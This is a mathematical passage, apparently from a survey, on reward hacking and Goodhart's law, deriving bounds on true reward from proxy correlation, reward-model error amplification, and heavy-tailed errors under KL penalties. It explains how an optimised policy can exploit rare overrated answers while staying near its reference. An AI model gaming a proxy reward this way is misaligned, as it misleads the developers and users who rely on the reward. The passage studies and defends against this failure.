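To find what $r$ implies for the true gain, let $\tilde z$ be the proxy reward minus its average under the reference policy, divided by its standard deviation, and let $z$ be the same for the true reward. Split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder $e$:

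$$z=r\tilde z+e.$$

Under the reference policy, $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. It is also uncorrelated with the proxy, because the average of $e\tilde z$ is $r-r=0$. Averaging both sides over the optimised policy's behaviour gives the true gain $g$, again in standard deviations:

$$g=\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}=ra+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e].$$

The last term is the only unknown. It equals $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L\,e]$, since multiplying by $L$ turns an average over the reference policy's behaviour into one over the optimised policy's. We can split $L$ in the same way, into $1+a\tilde z+h$, where $h$ has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The variance of $L$ is $\chi^2$, and the $a\tilde z$ term accounts for $a^2$ of it, so $h$ has variance $\chi^2-a^2$, which we call $b^2$.

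The parts $1$ and $a\tilde z$ contribute nothing, because $e$ averages to zero against both, and only $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[h\,e]$ is left. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The true gain therefore lies in the range

$$ra-b\sqrt{1-r^2}\ \le\ g\ \le\ ra+b\sqrt{1-r^2},\qquad b=\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

No narrower range is possible from $r$, $a$ and $b$ alone. The true gain equals the lower end when $e$ is a negative multiple of $h$, and the upper end when $e$ is a positive multiple. Liu and colleagues derive the same lower end using Lagrange multipliers, then prove that it is the global minimum. Fixing the mean, standard deviation and correlation restricts the possible true rewards to a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere has no local minimum other than its global one.

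### How the range changes with r

In the plant, $a=2$ and $b=\sqrt{13-4}=3$.

| Correlation r | Middle of range | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 3.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.60 | 3.60 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The middle of the range falls in a straight line, like the value of the sorting machine, but the lower end falls fastest near $r=1$. A drop from 1 to 0.99 lowers the middle by 0.02 and the lower end by 0.44, whereas a drop from 0.1 to 0 lowers the middle by 0.2 and the lower end by only about 0.22. The first small loss of correlation therefore does the most damage to the reward designers can guarantee, though it barely changes the reward they might expect on average.

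The lower end reaches zero when $ra=b\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which gives

$$r=\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

In the plant, the threshold correlation is 0.83. Above it, the optimised policy must do better than the reference policy, so reward hacking is impossible. Below it, reward hacking is possible but not certain. At $r=0$, the range of possible changes in true reward is symmetric around zero, so a gain of 3 standard deviations and a loss of 3 are both consistent with the correlation.

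The next table gives the true rewards that produce the lower end at each correlation, in standard deviations from their average.

| Routines | Proxy | True reward, r = 0.9 | True reward, r = 0.5 | True reward, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2 | 0.49 | −1.60 | −3 |
| Next four | 1 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1 |
| Middle three | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Slowest six | −1 | −1.05 | −0.79 | −0.33 |

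At $r=0$, true reward rises steadily with speed across the thirteen slower routines. The fastest routine, which the optimised policy uses, has a true reward so low that it brings the overall correlation down to zero. Designers who saw only the other thirteen would think speed was an excellent proxy.

A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, which explains why the lower end falls so steeply at first. Let $\alpha$ be the angle whose cosine is $r$, and let $\beta$ be the angle whose cosine is $a/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Then $\alpha$ separates the proxy from the true reward, and $\beta$ separates the proxy from the direction in which the policy has moved. The lower end of the range equals

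$$\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\cos(\alpha+\beta).$$

Reward hacking becomes possible when the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same form, but the angles here are weighted by the reference policy's visits. Cosine changes slowly near zero degrees, so a correlation close to 1 can still correspond to a sizeable angle, such as 8 degrees at $r=0.99$ or 26 degrees at $r=0.9$. In the plant, $\beta$ is 56 degrees, so reward hacking becomes possible once the other angle exceeds 34 degrees.

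The ends of the range are extreme cases. If every true reward with a given correlation is equally likely, the true gain averages exactly $ra$. In the plant, the optimised policy does worse than the reference policy for half of these true rewards at $r=0$, about 10% at $r=0.5$ and none at $r=0.9$.

Large losses would be even rarer in a bigger plant. With 14,000 routines and a policy that uses the fastest thousand, $a$ and $b$ could be the same as before. At $r=0$, however, the true gain would almost always lie within 0.1 of zero, because a thousand independent errors mostly cancel. But real errors often have a common cause. If the thousand fastest routines are all fast because they leave out the padding, they all break goods, and the loss can come close to the lower end.

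### What to estimate again when the environment changes

Throughout this derivation, $r$ is the correlation under the reference policy in one environment, so optimising the policy does not change it. At the junction, for example, cars that park on the ramp do not change $r$, and the damage appears in the formula as a large $b$.

A change in the environment can lower $r$, but combining the new $r$ with the old $a$ and $b$ usually gives the wrong range. Every quantity in the formula depends on where the reference policy spends its time, and a new environment changes that even if the policy stays the same. Suppose customers' orders change, and the reference policy now uses the fastest routine half the time. For a policy that uses only that routine, $\chi^2$ falls from 13 to 1. The proxy gain $a$, which was 2, can now be at most 1, because $a^2$ never exceeds $\chi^2$.

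Designers therefore have to estimate all of the following again in the new environment:

- the correlation $r$, over the reference policy's new behaviour;
- the mean and standard deviation of the proxy, which set $a$;
- the occupancy measures of both policies, which set $\chi^2$;
- the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy.

The true reward's mean matters because the formula gives a gain over the reference policy, whose return may have collapsed. An optimised policy that beats a failing reference policy by half a standard deviation can still be unacceptable. Multiplying the gain by the true reward's standard deviation converts it to ordinary units. If the standard deviation is £2 per box, a lower end of −1.60 means a possible loss of £3.20 per box. If it is £200, the possible loss is £320 per box.

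Estimating $r$ requires some true rewards, which are usually expensive. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs and using Fisher's transformation, a standard method for putting a confidence interval around a correlation. With 50 labelled pairs and a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. In the plant, the lower end of the range is 0.88 if $r$ is 0.94 but just below zero if $r$ is 0.83, so 50 labels are not quite enough to rule out reward hacking. With 500 labels, the interval starts at 0.88, and the lower end of the range at that correlation is 0.35. The method assumes independent observations and roughly normal rewards, so the interval would be unreliable if the pairs were consecutive steps of one run or the rewards had a heavy tail.

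### Two bounds on the loss

Laidlaw and colleagues published the first bound based on this correlation. In the same notation it is

$$g\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(a-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

They split the rewards the other way round, writing the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder, so they first bound $rg$ and then divide by $r$. They also apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the policy's whole movement $\chi^2$, although the known proxy gain already accounts for $a^2$ of it. Liu and colleagues' bound is the exact lower end derived above. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the two bounds compare as follows.

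| Correlation r | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.24 | −1.60 |
| 0.1 | −15.87 | −2.78 |
| 0 | no finite value | −3 |

The bounds always reach zero at the same correlation, so they rule out reward hacking in the same cases, but below that correlation they allow different amounts of loss. As $r$ approaches 0, the older bound falls without limit if the policy has moved in any direction other than the proxy's, because the bound divides by $r$. The largest possible loss in the plant is still 3 standard deviations at $r=0$, so an uncorrelated proxy cannot do unlimited damage there.

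For a given $\chi^2$, the largest gain the bound can guarantee shrinks as the correlation weakens, despite the factor $1/r$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound is never more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, which is $0.63\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at $r=0.9$, $0.27\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at $r=0.5$ and $0.05\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at $r=0.1$.

A negative bound is weak evidence of harm. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. For $r=0.5$, their construction has three state-action pairs, and the reference policy spends a third of its time in each. Their (proxy, true) rewards are (1, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A policy can choose between the first two pairs but cannot avoid the third.

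Always choosing (1, 1) over (0, −1) is better on both rewards. Here $a$ is 0.41 and $b$ is 0.71, so the true gain could be anywhere between −0.41 and 0.82. The actual gain is 0.82, the top of the range. The two bounds always have the same sign, so the tighter one cannot guarantee this improvement either.

The bounds also limit the value gap, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. If the reference policy is within 1 standard deviation of the best, a lower bound of 0.49 means the optimised policy is within 0.51 of the best, while a lower bound of −1.60 allows a shortfall of up to 2.60.

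### Choosing a policy by its worst case

Designers can use a lower bound to choose a policy as well as to judge one. Liu and colleagues consider every true reward that has a given mean $M$, standard deviation $V$ and correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They then look for the policy with the highest return under the worst of these rewards, which is called a *max-min* objective:

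$$\max_\pi\min_R J(\pi,R)=\max_\pi\left[M+V\left(ra-b\sqrt{1-r^2}\right)\right].$$

The values of $M$ and $V$ do not affect which policy scores highest, so designers need to know only $r$ to apply the objective. At $r=1$, the objective is to maximise the proxy. At $r=0$, it is to keep $b$ as small as possible, and no policy can score higher than the reference policy, for which $b$ is zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead maximise the bracket in their own bound, $a-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. This penalises all of the policy's movement, including the part that raises the proxy, so the two objectives can rank policies differently. We can compare the plant's policy ($a=2$, $b=3$) with a more cautious one ($a=1$, $b=0.5$).

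At $r=0.9$ the cautious policy is better under both objectives, and at $r=0.95$ the plant's policy is. At $r=0.92$ the max-min objective gives the cautious policy 0.72 and the plant's 0.66, while the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues gives them 0.56 and 0.59. The two objectives rank the policies differently only in a narrow band of correlations in this example, so an error in estimating $r$ could easily matter more than the choice of objective.

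Because $r$ is hard to know, Liu and colleagues also suggest that future work measure, for each possible $r$, how far a policy's worst case falls short of the best achievable worst case. Designers would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Guarding against every true reward with the right correlation can make a policy too cautious, since many of those rewards are implausible. A true reward for traffic probably depends on a few quantities, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights that are zero or positive. This rules out rewards like the one in the $r=0$ column above, where a single routine is terrible, unless some feature distinguishes that routine. If the true reward depends on something missing from the list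 of features, such as whether the boxes contain padding, the worst case over the listed features can understate how badly the policy could do.

### States the reference policy never visits

Both bounds apply only if the optimised policy stays within the state-action pairs that the reference policy sometimes visits, because $r$ does not constrain the true reward anywhere else. If the plant's optimised policy used a fifteenth routine that the reference policy never used, the ratio $L$ would have a zero denominator, $\chi^2$ would be infinite, and there would be no finite lower end.

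Very rare states are almost as bad. Suppose the reference policy spends a millionth of its time on one state-action pair and the optimised policy spends all its time there, again with a proxy gain of 2. Then $\chi^2$ is about a million and $b$ is about 1,000. The lower end is −434 standard deviations at $r=0.9$, and still about −43 at $r=0.999$. A car parked indefinitely on the motorway ramp is close to this case.

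The restriction also excludes harmless improvements. If a policy can do better only by visiting a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, neither bound can certify the improvement, however large it is.

Designers can extend the bounds to unvisited states only by adding other information, such as the lowest possible true reward in those states. For a small grid, Liu and colleagues multiply this lowest reward by the share of time that the policy spends in unvisited pairs, and add the result to the bound. A policy that spends 0.1% of its time in such pairs, where the true reward could be as low as −1,000, loses at most 1 point through them. If the lowest reward were −1,000,000, it could lose 1,000 points. Without a limit on how low the reward can be, there is no guarantee for a policy that spends any time in unvisited states.

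Such visits are hard even to detect in large environments. Both methods estimate $L$ with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. For a pair that only the optimised policy visits, the correct output is infinite, but an insufficiently trained network outputs a moderate number. The penalty is then too small where it matters most.

### Coverage as an amplification factor

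When the proxy is a trained reward model, developers often know its average error rather than its correlation with the true reward. Its training data typically come from earlier versions of the language model, and optimisation then moves the language model towards answers that are rare in those data. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the resulting loss of accuracy, which they call reward shift.

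Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root mean square error on its training distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, and let $D_\pi$ be the distribution of prompts and answers after optimisation. With the same change of averages as before, the error in the optimised policy's return is the average of $L$ times the reward model's error over the training distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

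$$\bigl|J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi,R)\bigr|\ \le\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi\,\Vert\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\varepsilon.$$

The square root is the *coverage coefficient*, which Tang and colleagues describe as an amplification factor. In the plant it is $\sqrt{14}$, or 3.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model has a root mean square error of 0.05, the optimised policy's return could be wrong by up to 0.19. The error is this large if the model is exact on thirteen routines and wrong by 0.19 on the fastest. Averaging over fourteen routines makes the model's error smaller, but a policy that uses only the fastest routine incurs the full 0.19. If the error were 0.05 on every routine, it would not be amplified.

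A constant error is also harmless when designers only want to compare policies, because it adds the same amount to every return. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds regret using a centred error, which is the error minus its average for each prompt. In the plant, which has only one situation, centring reduces the coefficient from $\sqrt{14}$ to $\sqrt{13}$. More importantly, a reward model that overrates every answer by 0.3 has a centred error of zero.

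The amplification is not just a product of loose mathematics. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that draw answers from a language model and choose among them with an imperfect reward model. They measure coverage by $C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$ from the reference model. For any such method and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the reference model allows, they prove that some true reward and reward model make the method fall short of a comparison policy, with coverage at most $C$, by at least

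$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a reference model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time. A policy that always gives this answer has $C=100$. A root mean square error of 0.05 over all answers allows an error of 0.5 on this answer, so the reward model cannot reliably separate it from a mediocre answer of similar rarity. At this level of coverage, the theorem gives a worst-case loss of at least 0.125, whichever method the developers use and however many answers they draw. Huang and colleagues also give a method, based on a chi-squared penalty, that achieves the best possible guarantee up to constant factors. Better selection can therefore avoid extra loss, but removing the rest requires a more accurate reward model or a reference model that gives good answers more often.

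Testing on more prompts does not reduce the amplified error either. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's measured reward-model score and its true score by a sum that includes a sampling error and the reward shift error. More test prompts shrink the sampling error but not the reward shift error, because the reward model's errors persist however many answers it scores.

The coverage coefficient also combines the two causes of lost correlation. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts, which is an imposed shift, and another for the change in the policy's answers. Suppose medical questions make up 4% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the prompts after deployment, while the mix within each group stays the same. The prompt factor is then

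$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{0.04}+\frac{0.6^2}{0.96}}\approx 2.1.$$

With a reward model error of 0.05, the estimated return could therefore be off by up to about 0.1 even if the language model had not changed. If optimisation changed its answers enough to give a policy factor of 3, the limit would rise to about 0.31. Labelling more medical questions would reduce the prompt factor. Reducing the policy factor would require labelling answers from the optimised model or strengthening the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

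## Why a high average correlation says little about the highest-scoring options

For a given correlation, the bounds above usually allow both a gain and a loss of true reward. Which one happens depends largely on the errors in the highest proxy scores, because optimisation favours the options with those scores. A correlation averages over all the options, so a few extreme errors can leave it almost unchanged and still determine which option scores highest.

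### Selecting the top fraction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple model. Each candidate, which might be a policy, a trained model or a single answer, has a true reward $G$, and its proxy score $M$ differs from this by an error $\xi$:

$$M=G+\xi.$$

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the true reward the goal, the proxy the measure and the error the discrepancy. In most of their cases, the error is independent of the true reward. If $\varepsilon$ is the error's standard deviation divided by the true reward's, the correlation over all candidates is $r=1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, so a correlation of 0.9 means $\varepsilon$ is about 0.48. Optimisation keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy scores, such as the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the average true reward of these candidates and the correlation between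 proxy and true reward among them.

In the mildest case, the true reward and the error are both normally distributed. A candidate that scores $m$ above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward $r^2m$ above average. At $r=0.9$, each extra point on the proxy adds 0.81 points of expected true reward, however high the score already is.

The correlation falls from 0.9 across all candidates to 0.65 in the top 10% by proxy score, 0.54 in the top 1% and 0.36 in the top millionth. This happens because selection narrows the range of proxy scores, while the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't predict varies as much as before. A low correlation among the top candidates is therefore not in itself a sign of harm.

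### How the shape of the error changes the outcome

Other error distributions lead to very different outcomes at the same overall correlation. In the invented example below, the overall correlation is 0.9 in every column. True reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so candidates picked at random average 0.5. The power-law error has a density proportional to $x^{-5}$ above a minimum value. Each entry is the average true reward of the selected candidates.

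| Selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Top millionth | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

To reach a proxy score of $m$, a perfect candidate needs an error of at least $m-1$, and a worthless one needs an error of at least $m$. The quality of the selected candidates depends on how much rarer the larger error is. With normal errors, the perfect candidate's advantage grows without limit as $m$ rises, so the selected candidates keep getting better.

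With exponential errors, a perfect candidate is about 1,300 times as likely to pass as a worthless one at any threshold above 1. Because this ratio is constant, making selection stricter than the top 14% doesn't change the mix of selected candidates in this example.

With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises. A perfect candidate is 16 times as likely as a worthless one to reach a score of 2, but only 1.5 times as likely to reach 11 and 1.04 times as likely to reach 101. At very high thresholds, almost every candidate that passes has an enormous error, and true reward hardly affects which ones pass. The selected candidates therefore increasingly resemble a random sample.

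Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these three outcomes hold generally for independent errors and a bounded true reward. As selection becomes stricter, average true reward approaches its maximum, a plateau or the average of all candidates, depending on how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve, a higher correlation only delays the decline in true reward.

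Their theorem also applies to log-normal errors, for which El-Mhamdi and Hoang found numerically that true reward rose, fell and then rose again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof and doubted that the computation was reliable. Log-normal errors belong to the third group, so true reward must eventually return to the average and the second rise can't last.

### Why the correlation turns negative

Power-law errors can also make the correlation among the top candidates negative, so that the higher of two scores tends to belong to the worse candidate. This can happen because the average amount by which large errors exceed a threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. If the density of the error is proportional to $x^{-\beta}$, errors above a threshold $x$ exceed it by $x/(\beta-2)$ on average, whereas for exponential errors the average excess is the same at every threshold.

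Take $\beta=5$, as in the table, and select the candidates that score at least 2. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 1. Those that pass overshoot by a third of that on average, so their mean score is 2.33. A worthless candidate needs an error of at least 2, which is much rarer, but those that pass overshoot by two thirds and have a mean score of 2.67. In general, for a threshold $m$ high enough that every candidate needs a sizeable error to pass,

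$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\ge m,\ G=g]=m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

This decreases as $g$ rises, so among the selected candidates, those with lower true rewards have higher average scores, and the correlation is negative. In the example, the correlation is 0.9 over all candidates but about −0.23 in the top 10%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation among selected candidates can fall to about −0.5, when $\beta$ is close to 4, even if the error is tiny compared with the true reward. With still stricter selection, it stays negative but approaches zero.

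They distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law by the correlation among the top candidates. In the *weak* form, it falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless. In the *strong* form, it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

That harm is relative to stopping the optimisation earlier. If the error is independent of the true reward, a higher true reward never makes a candidate less likely to pass the threshold, so the selected candidates are never worse on average than a random sample. In the strong form with independent errors, further optimisation therefore loses an earlier gain, but this is not reward hacking if the reference policy is random selection.

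When the true reward also has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. If the true reward has the heavier tail, extreme scores come mostly from truly exceptional candidates, and the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, that correlation turns negative, but possibly only after very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations, with an overall correlation of 0.99999, it turned negative only at about the top four-millionth of candidates.

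### A rule of thumb for when to stop

From the case of a bounded true reward and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a warning against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{r^{-2}-1}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 48% (the paper prints 49%), and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

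The rule assumes independent power-law errors and gives only an order of magnitude, because it leaves out factors that depend on the exponent. In the table's power-law column, average true reward peaks at 0.87 at about the top 13%, while stopping at 48% would give only 0.75. With normal errors, designers would have no reason to stop. The rule is a precaution for designers who know the correlation but not the shape of the error distribution's tail.

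### When the error depends on the true reward

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption in two cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The expected true reward of candidates above a high threshold $m$ is then approximately

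$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, true reward rises by 0.8 points for each point of proxy if the covariance is zero, by 0.70 if it is 0.3 and by 1.08 if it is −0.3. The slope is positive whenever the overall correlation is positive, so dependence changes only how fast true reward rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form, because true reward keeps rising even as the correlation among the top candidates approaches zero. They reserve "strong" for cases where true reward falls to its minimum, so by their definition independent power-law errors produce only the weak form.

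Their second case is strong by either definition. True reward follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and candidates with low true reward are much more likely to have large errors. If the errors over all candidates have a power-law tail that thins out as $x^{-3}$, and the smallest error is 0.1, the overall correlation between proxy and true reward is above 0.99. True reward averages almost 11 among the top 1 in 20,000 candidates by proxy score, but practically zero, the lowest possible value, among the top 1 in 27 million, because nearly all of these scored that high through an enormous error.

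Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that true reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is compatible with the earlier results because they compare tails at the same threshold, which fewer candidates pass when the tail is lighter. In their formulas, once errors dominate, the average true reward is about equal to the fraction of candidates selected, whatever the tail's exponent, so selecting the same fraction gives about the same average true reward for any of these tails.

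El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which expected true reward falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward, so the overall correlation can be as close to 1 as one likes. But the errors have a heavier tail for worse candidates, so the highest scores come from ever worse candidates as selection becomes stricter.

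Heavy tails are not even necessary if the size of the error depends on the true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors and a bounded true reward, ever stricter selection leads to whichever level of true reward has the most variable errors, and that level can be below the average of all candidates. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example where true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the mean have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The overall correlation is 0.52, but extreme scores come almost entirely from the middling candidates. Expected true reward therefore approaches 1, the top of the middling range, although true reward itself has no upper limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better of the middling candidates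 still pass a high threshold more often.)

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect in *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal. Correct answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c>\mu_w$, but wrong answers vary more, $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best correct one after roughly $N^\star$ answers, where

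$$\ln N^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this takes about 3,000 answers. If the second standard deviation is 1.5 instead, it takes about 7 answers. Accuracy rises at first, while the difference in means matters most, and later falls towards zero.

### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender to show how such errors might arise when an algorithm changes its user. Each item is a number, and the user prefers items close to a personal taste of 0.2. The user's preference also drifts towards the items the algorithm has already shown. After each item, the user says whether the next should be higher or lower, and the algorithm moves in that direction by steps that shrink over time. The candidates are 100,000 versions of this algorithm with different initial step sizes.

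The proxy and the true reward both add up the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but they use different assumptions about how much the recommendations change the user's taste. After 100 rounds, the original taste still accounts for a third of the user's preference under the proxy's assumptions, but only 5% for the real user. The proxy therefore greatly underestimates this change.

The correlation between proxy and true reward was 0.8 across all candidates. But the candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true reward of only 986. Another candidate had a true reward of 56,539, so choosing by the proxy lost more than 98% of the available true reward. The two candidates had similar step sizes, 0.19 and 0.31.

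Much of the loss comes from the formula for satisfaction. An item that misses the user's current preference by 0.1 adds about 100 points, while an exact match adds 100,000. A single lucky round can therefore outweigh all the others, and a small change in step size can turn a near-exact match into an ordinary one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it does show that the top choice can be almost worthless even when the correlation is 0.8, and that testing on a wrongly modelled user would not reveal the problem.

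### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep a language model close to the reference policy, hoping this will prevent it from exploiting rare errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, which they define as a tail that thins out more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target.

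The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above it. Now make these answers more frequent, all by the same factor, until they account for a share $c/t$ of the total, and make all other answers slightly rarer. The average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of answers now scores more than $t$. The KL divergence is approximately

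$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

As $t$ grows, the product of the share $c/t$ and the logarithm goes to zero if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than $t$. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows as fast as $t$, so the product does not vanish. The table shows the result for $c=10$.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, tail $t^{-3}$ | KL divergence, tail $e^{-t}$ |
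|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the policy can make the same gain in proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. It behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time and gives an answer the proxy greatly overrates in the remaining 0.01%. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can't raise its average noticeably. Proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while true reward stays no higher than before, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the overrated answers are dangerous, giving them even 0.01% of the time could create a safety problem that an average would hide.

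The result for distributions of rewards also holds for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. A model that chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can reproduce any reweighting of its possible texts. The chi-squared divergence from the previous section would reflect the change, since for the power-law tail it rises from about 100,000 in the first row to 10 million in the second.

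By contrast, if the error has light tails and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. The example with middling candidates showed that independence matters.

The theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that many other policies also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They expect trouble mainly when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Bounding the proxy reward would prevent the effect, but it could distort tasks where extreme outcomes matter. Capping a trading program's rewards, for instance, would remove its incentive to avoid huge losses.

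Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the mechanism by giving a language model's proxy reward a heavy tail. They raised the size of each reward to a power between 6 and 10, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, and used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising, while the stand-in score rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on Rényi divergences, which weigh large changes in probability more heavily, the stand-in score levelled off instead. Part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall, because they kept the same coefficient and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

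### How heavy the tails of reward models are

The threat this mechanism poses to real systems depends on the tails of their reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

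The researchers also searched for texts that the larger reward model overrated. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only 0.02 points of reward. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain reward with almost no KL divergence. This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for these reward models.

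A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about errors that occur once in a million, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard statistical model for extremes or check whether their estimates were stable. With 100 observations beyond the threshold, the usual formula for that model gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the tail's shape, so such a sample could barely distinguish an exponential tail (shape 0) from a power law with shape 0.2.

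In newer work, Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a small language model to attack one of these reward models with meaningless token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A light tail under the reference policy therefore doesn't guarantee a light tail for the texts an optimised policy produces.

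*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This does not contradict the other results, because the paper defines "heavy" differently. It rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for rare, extremely large scores.

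The distribution of scores alone can't show whether the top answers are good, because a high score may reflect quality or a scoring error. Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test. Yano and colleagues had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, a wrong answer eventually gets the highest score as more answers are sampled.

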